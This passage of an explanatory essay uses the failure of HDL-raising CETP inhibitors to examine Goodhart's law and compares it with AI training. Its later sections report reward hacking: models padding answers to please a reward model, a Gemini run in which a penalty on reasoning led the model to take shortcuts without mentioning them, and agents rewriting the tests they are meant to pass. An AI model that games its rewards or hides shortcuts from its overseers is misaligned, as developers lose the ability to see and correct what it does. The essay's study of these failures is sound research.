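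Measurement error may not be the full explanation. According to an ACCELERATE investigator, the trial's 37% fall in LDL was measured by beta quantification, yet apoB fell by only 19%. Armitage and colleagues suspect that the true fall in LDL was also about 19%. Another possibility is that CETP inhibitors leave each LDL particle with less cholesterol, as *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* describes for anacetrapib. LDL cholesterol could then fall further than the number of particles, and the number of particles seems to be what matters for arteries.

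### Testing HDL with inherited variants

Mendelian randomization uses inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. A parent passes on one of two copies of each gene at random, so people who inherit a variant that raises HDL should not differ from others, on average, in smoking, weight or income. If HDL protects arteries, people with the variant should have fewer heart attacks. The method requires that the variant affect heart disease only through HDL. Prentice set a very similar requirement for drugs when he warned about pathways that bypass the surrogate.

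*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight and colleagues, 2012) tested whether higher HDL prevents heart attacks, using a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers had about 5.5 mg/dl more HDL cholesterol than non-carriers but similar levels of other risk factors. If the observational relationship were causal, carriers would have had 13% fewer heart attacks, but their odds of a heart attack were 0.99 times those of non-carriers (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). A score that combined 14 HDL-raising variants also showed no significant benefit, although its interval of 0.68 to 1.26 was wide enough to include a fairly large one. A similar score for LDL did predict heart attacks, so the method could detect a real cause.

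Variants in the CETP gene are a poor test of whether HDL protects against coronary disease, because they usually change apoB as well, but they are a good guide to what a CETP inhibitor might do. One team searched the genes of 58,469 people for variants that disable a copy of CETP and found only 60 carriers. The carriers had 22.6 mg/dl more HDL cholesterol and 12.2 mg/dl less LDL cholesterol than other people. Across all the studies the team pooled, carriers' odds of coronary disease were 0.70 times those of non-carriers. The study cannot separate the effect of higher HDL from that of lower LDL. The result is close to the 0.69 that the cohort association predicts for an HDL rise of that size, but a lifetime of lower LDL could also explain much of the difference.

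A study of 151,217 Chinese adults in the China Kadoorie Biobank comes closer to separating the effects of raising HDL cholesterol from those of lowering LDL. In this group, CETP variants raised HDL strongly but did not lower LDL. Carrying more of these variants made no clear difference to the risk of major vascular events (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.04). Both the cholesterol changes and the lack of a clear effect on vascular events resemble the results for dalcetrapib.

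Shortly before the REVEAL results appeared, Brian Ference and colleagues reported on a genetic study of 102,837 people, comparing those whose CETP variants mimicked a CETP inhibitor with those whose variants did not. Among people who also had variants that mimic a statin, the CETP variants were less protective, and apoB differed less between the groups than LDL cholesterol did. The team predicted that adding a CETP inhibitor to a statin would reduce risk in proportion to the fall in apoB, which is what REVEAL then showed. The review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* adds that, for each unit reduction in apoB, CETP variants protect as well as variants that mimic statins, ezetimibe or PCSK9 inhibitors (another class of LDL drug). One of the review's authors has an interest in the question, being affiliated with the company developing a newer CETP inhibitor.

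HDL particles may still have some protective role. Sviridov argues that HDL cholesterol is a "witness" to the flow of cholesterol out of the arteries. In humans, he writes, almost 90% of the cholesterol on its way to the liver first passes from HDL to VLDL and LDL, a step that CETP inhibitors block. HDL cholesterol can then rise because the cholesterol is stuck in HDL, much as Fielding and Havel had feared. Several studies of torcetrapib found no change in how much cholesterol patients excreted. If Sviridov is right, a treatment that sped up the flow might still work, but HDL cholesterol would be a bad way to judge it.

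### Obicetrapib and the return to LDL

CETP inhibitors survived as drugs for lowering LDL and apoB rather than raising HDL. One of them, obicetrapib, from the Dutch company NewAmsterdam Pharma, cut LDL cholesterol by 35% to 40% in late-stage trials, according to MedPath's *NewAmsterdam's Obicetrapib Receives EMA Validation for European Review*. The European Medicines Agency recommended approval in July 2026. Its *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) gives the drug's benefit as lower LDL cholesterol in two 52-week trials and does not mention HDL, heart attacks or survival. The summary lists hypertension among the most common side effects but gives no rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the drug raises blood pressure as little as anacetrapib did or by more.

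The European Commission approved obicetrapib in September 2026, alone and combined with ezetimibe, making it the first CETP inhibitor to reach the market. Menarini (2026), which will sell it in Europe, announced the decision. According to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), the approval requires the companies to submit the final results of PREVAIL, an outcome trial. PREVAIL began in March 2022 and enrolled more than 9,500 patients. Its investigators planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026, and pharmanow.live reports that results are due in early 2027.

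European doctors can prescribe obicetrapib before anyone knows whether it prevents heart attacks. The case for it is much stronger than torcetrapib's was in 2004, because other drugs that lower LDL have a long record of preventing heart attacks, and the REVEAL trial showed a benefit from a drug that works the same way as obicetrapib. But torcetrapib also lowered LDL, and only an outcome trial could show its other effects.

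### A genetically supported target that also failed

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached. Mendelian randomization studies had linked lifelong low Lp(a) to less heart disease, whereas similar studies had not supported a protective effect of HDL. Pelacarsen, a monthly injection from Novartis, reduces the body's production of the extra protein. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports the results of the drug's outcome trial, which compared it with placebo in 8,322 patients with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a).

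Pelacarsen cut Lp(a) by 78%. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of patients on the drug had a major cardiovascular event, against 12.1% on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15). Patients who started with the highest Lp(a) levels did no better. Deaths were also about equal in the two groups, whereas torcetrapib had increased them. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) called the outcome "unexpectedly neutral".

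The investigators suggest that a few years of low Lp(a) may not protect people as a lifetime of it does, and that good control of other risks left little room for improvement. 35% of the pelacarsen group stopped treatment early, compared with 18% of the placebo group, which would have diluted any effect. The confidence interval still includes a benefit of up to 10%.

Genetic effects last a lifetime, while drug trials last only a few years. This difference can explain why lowering a real cause late in life achieves little, but it strengthens the genetic case against HDL, because if decades of higher HDL cholesterol do not prevent heart attacks, a few years of it are unlikely to. It is still unknown whether lowering Lp(a) for a few years prevents heart attacks. Outcome trials are still running for olpasiran and lepodisiran, which lower Lp(a) by more than 90%, and for muvalaplin, which lowers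 it by about 85%.

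## What kind of proxy failure this was, and how far it resembles AI training

Torcetrapib failed in two ways. The large rise in HDL cholesterol did not prevent heart attacks, and some other effect of the drug, perhaps the rise in aldosterone, harmed patients. Goodhart's law describes the first failure well, but whether it covers the second is debatable.

Few authors, if any, have used torcetrapib to think about AI. Ewart drew a lesson from it for family doctors, and Fleming used it to warn other statisticians about surrogate endpoints. Writers on Goodhart's law in AI mostly use other examples, so the parallels between HDL and AI training are inferences rather than established findings.

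### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four types, which Scott Garrabrant first listed in 2017.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting its highest values also selects large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is rarely the best. For HDL, such noise would make the benefit smaller than the cohort studies implied, but wouldn't eliminate it. In ACCELERATE, however, the cohort association predicted that risk would fall by about 60%, while the trial's confidence interval allowed a fall of 9% at most.

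HDL seems to have failed as a target well within its normal range, so extremal Goodhart may not explain torcetrapib's failure. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. That would fit if HDL protected people at ordinary levels but stopped doing so at the 83 mg/dl that torcetrapib produced. However, dalcetrapib raised HDL by only about 11 mg/dl, less than one 15 mg/dl step in the cohort studies, and it showed no benefit either. People who inherit slightly higher HDL through the endothelial lipase gene also did not have fewer heart attacks.

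Torcetrapib's failure best fits causal Goodhart, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not change the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version "metric manipulation", in which a teacher raises the grades without teaching the students anything. Similarly, a CETP inhibitor raises HDL cholesterol by keeping cholesterol inside HDL particles. It does not make patients thinner or stop them smoking, and such differences may explain why people with high HDL are healthier. The fit is not exact, because torcetrapib also lowered apoB. Dalcetrapib is a cleaner example because it did not change apoB.

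Garrabrant suggested that you can recognize this type of failure because it goes away if you select cases in which the proxy is already high, instead of raising it yourself. HDL fits this description, since people with naturally high HDL have fewer heart attacks, but raising HDL with a drug does not seem to prevent them. Garrabrant also thought that people often avoid naive causal errors, and that most examples sound silly, like eating caviar to become rich. He could not think of a good example in AI. Torcetrapib suggests that he was too optimistic about people. The error is easy to avoid when the causes are well known, but in 2004 nobody knew whether raising HDL would prevent heart attacks.

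Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. In the usual story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Torcetrapib itself had no goals, but Pfizer had a financial interest in drugs that improved the measures regulators accepted. Still, there is little sign that Pfizer was gaming HDL. The FDA's usual threshold was for LDL, and Pfizer itself paid for the trial that exposed the harm.

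### Whether the deaths count

*against proxy*, a philosophy paper from 2026, links Goodhart's law to reward hacking in AI and says that "it is not entirely clear what the problem is" in such cases. It is also unclear what kind of proxy failure led to the deaths in ILLUMINATE. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. Judged only by results, raising HDL looks like the weak form and torcetrapib looks like the strong form.

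The deaths are arguably an example of Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* describes as optimization amplifying slight differences between what we say we want and what we really want. Pfizer wanted patients to live longer, but it pursued higher HDL, a measurement that contained no information about aldosterone. The choice of dose might have made this worse. HDL rose far more on high doses than on low ones, so a developer who cared only about HDL would choose a high dose. Side effects usually grow with the dose too.

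The case against calling the deaths an example of Goodhart's law is stronger. Both papers on the law concern harm caused by optimizing the measure, but evacetrapib and anacetrapib raised HDL more than torcetrapib did without similar harm. Torcetrapib would also have raised aldosterone even if raising HDL had protected arteries. The deaths are therefore better described as ordinary drug toxicity, which was not caused by the rise in HDL and would not show up in HDL measurements.

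### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians have a term for the combined result that leaves this question open. In a surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes outcomes worse. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, cite Tyler VanderWeele's 2013 paper for the idea. In the simplest case, where effects add up and are the same for everyone,

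$$\text{total effect on risk} = (a \times b) + c$$

where $a$ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $b$ is the surrogate's effect on risk, and $c$ is the treatment's effect on risk by all other routes. If the surrogate is protective, $b$ is negative, and a treatment that raises the surrogate has a beneficial $a \times b$. The total is still harmful whenever $c$ is larger than that benefit. If the surrogate does nothing, any harmful $c$ is enough.

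For torcetrapib, $c$ is the harm from the drug's other effects. The more HDL protects, the larger that harm must have been. Hazard ratios multiply, so this sum uses their logarithms.

A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome offers no protection against the paradox. Xu and colleagues show this with a treatment $A$, assigned to half the patients at random, and a background trait $X$, which half of them have:

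$$S = A + \alpha X + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = -A + \alpha X + \text{noise}$$

The treatment raises the surrogate $S$ by 1 and lowers the outcome $Y$ by 1, where a higher $Y$ is better. A trait that differs between patients raises both, and $\alpha$ is its influence relative to the treatment's. The correlation between $S$ and $Y$ is $(\alpha^2 - 1)/(\alpha^2 + 5)$. When $\alpha$ is 10, the correlation is 0.94, yet a doctor who gave the treatment to raise $S$ would harm every patient. For HDL, the trait could be anything that both improves some people's health and raises their HDL.

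The paradox can occur even when $c$ is zero, if patients differ. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 10 points in two-thirds of patients, for whom the surrogate makes no difference, and lowers it by 5 points in the other third, whom it protects. The surrogate rises by 5 points on average, but outcomes get worse. Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia wrote about criteria for surrogates in 2007, and some intuitive criteria fail to rule out the paradox.

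### Reward models and answer length

AI developers use surrogates because their real goal is expensive to measure, much as it is for drug companies. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification as any failure of the reward to rank outputs in the order the developers' true objective would.

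The classic measurement of what happens next is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments, they let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller ones and watched the large model's score. In the simpler of their two methods, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the best. The true score followed

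$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Beyond that, the optimized answers are worse than the originals. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data made the decline milder.

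Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their famous curve mainly to extremal Goodhart, so the curve is not a good parallel to HDL, where even a small rise showed no benefit. Their discussion of answer length is a closer parallel. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length itself, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. This is causal Goodhart, with informativeness as the common cause. Length can also fail through extremal Goodhart, if longer answers are better only up to a point. They offered both as hypothetical examples, though they had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

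Later work has greatly strengthened the example. According to Wang and colleagues, Singhal and co-workers found that answers kept getting longer during training, and that length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement. Reward models that grade each step of an argument give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. Models trained directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, develop similar biases. Wang and colleagues also report that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but often do worse than other reward models when developers use them for training. As with HDL, predicting well did not make them good targets for optimization.

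### A penalty on what a model admits

A training run that Google reported in October 2026 is an even closer parallel. Google's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes write that they are taking a shortcut to earn their reward. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

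*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% figure accurately reflects the increase in shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

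In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The rise in shortcuts, however, might have happened without the penalty as training went on.

Mentions of shortcuts were a useful proxy because a model that takes a shortcut often writes about it. The penalty suppressed the mentions but did not stop the shortcuts, much as dalcetrapib raised HDL but did not prevent heart attacks. The damage was worse in one respect, because Google's developers also lost some of their ability to see what the model was doing. The nearest medical equivalent is that CETP inhibitors distorted the standard LDL test, so its results overstated the drugs' benefit.

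### Evidence across treatments

The cohort studies compared people, but Pfizer needed to compare treatments and learn whether drugs that raise HDL more also prevent more heart attacks. A surrogate has trial-level surrogacy if treatments' effects on it predict their effects on the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this idea to companies that modify AI products, with each modification corresponding to one clinical trial. Such a company can quickly score a new version of a customer support chatbot, for example, on a set of test questions called an eval. To learn whether the new version actually helps customers, the company needs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version.

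Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criterion without trial-level surrogacy, and vice versa. For example, a company's changes to its AI model might affect customers only through the length of the answers, with longer answers helping in half the cases and annoying people equally in the other half. Prentice's criterion then holds within every case, but knowing that a change lengthens answers does not tell the company whether to adopt it. Conversely, the changes might always improve accuracy and speed together, while the eval measures only accuracy and customers care only about speed. Prentice's criterion then fails because the benefit does not come through accuracy, but the eval still predicts the outcome perfectly.

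Only a record of past modifications can show whether an eval has this property. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, with a language model's rating of how informative each headline was as the proxy and clicks as the outcome. After correction for measurement noise, the effect on the rating explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Under the resulting rule, a headline would have needed an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale to be accepted without an A/B test.

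The AI judge's errors can also reverse a result. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, a new version is better by 2 percentage points, but the judge is 3 points less likely to rate its good answers as good. The eval then shows the new version as slightly worse, and adding test questions reduces the random error in that result without correcting it.

The four CETP inhibitor trials offer a rough illustration of the same approach. From the smallest effect on HDL to the largest, dalcetrapib made no clear difference, torcetrapib did harm, anacetrapib helped slightly and evacetrapib made no clear difference. There is no obvious trend, but four trials are too few to establish one, since even a correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant. The results do not follow the fall in apoB either, because torcetrapib lowered apoB and still did harm. Schultzberg's method assumes that the next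 treatment resembles past ones, and a drug with a new side effect breaks that assumption however good the surrogate is.

Once a company relies on an eval, it stops running A/B tests on the modifications that score well, so it no longer learns whether high scores still lead to good outcomes. The tests it still runs cover only the doubtful cases, and their results can look the same as before even if the relationship between scores and outcomes has failed elsewhere. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random sample of the high-scoring modifications anyway. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they approve drugs on LDL alone. The European requirement that obicetrapib's makers submit the results of PREVAIL serves a similar purpose to Schultzberg's random sample, although it applies to one particular drug.

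### Where the comparison breaks down

Torcetrapib was one fixed molecule, whereas training a language model is a search over an enormous number of possible outputs. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, explain why this makes small errors dangerous. A judge can be right about nearly everything a model normally writes and still overrate a few rare, bad outputs. In their simplified model, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs is bad at first, the judge overrates those outputs by a margin $\gamma$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. Afterward the fraction $p$ of bad outputs satisfies

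$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\, e^{\beta\gamma}$$

If one output in a thousand is bad at the start of training and $\beta\gamma$ is 10, about 96% are bad by the end. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with ordinary outputs did not stop this, but deliberately including outputs that training might come to favor helped. Pfizer's chemists also searched through candidate molecules, but nothing suggests that selecting for HDL favored those that raise aldosterone, so AI training is the harder case in this respect.

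Torcetrapib also could not react to being measured, so its story has no parallel to adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues left adversarial Goodhart out of their results because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, but warned that this might change. Wang and colleagues now describe AI agents that rewrite the software tests they are supposed to pass, and models that exploit the known biases of an AI judge.

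ILLUMINATE counted deaths, which are a clear outcome whatever a patient's HDL. AI developers often have to check one proxy against another. The "true" score in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from a reward model, and they point out that human ratings can also be wrong, as when a robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Some AI products have countable outcomes. For instance, Schultzberg's support chatbot succeeds if it solves the problem without a human and the customer does not get in touch again within seven days. It is much harder to measure whether a long answer was honest, or whether a model's reasoning left something out.

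Pfizer also stopped the trial and abandoned the drug within a day of the board's recommendation, before any doctor had prescribed it outside a trial. Developers can stop a training run or an A/B test just as quickly, so this difference is smaller than it may seem. But the board could recognize the excess deaths only because it had a comparison group. A company that releases a new model based on evals alone has no such group and may not find out that it should withdraw it.
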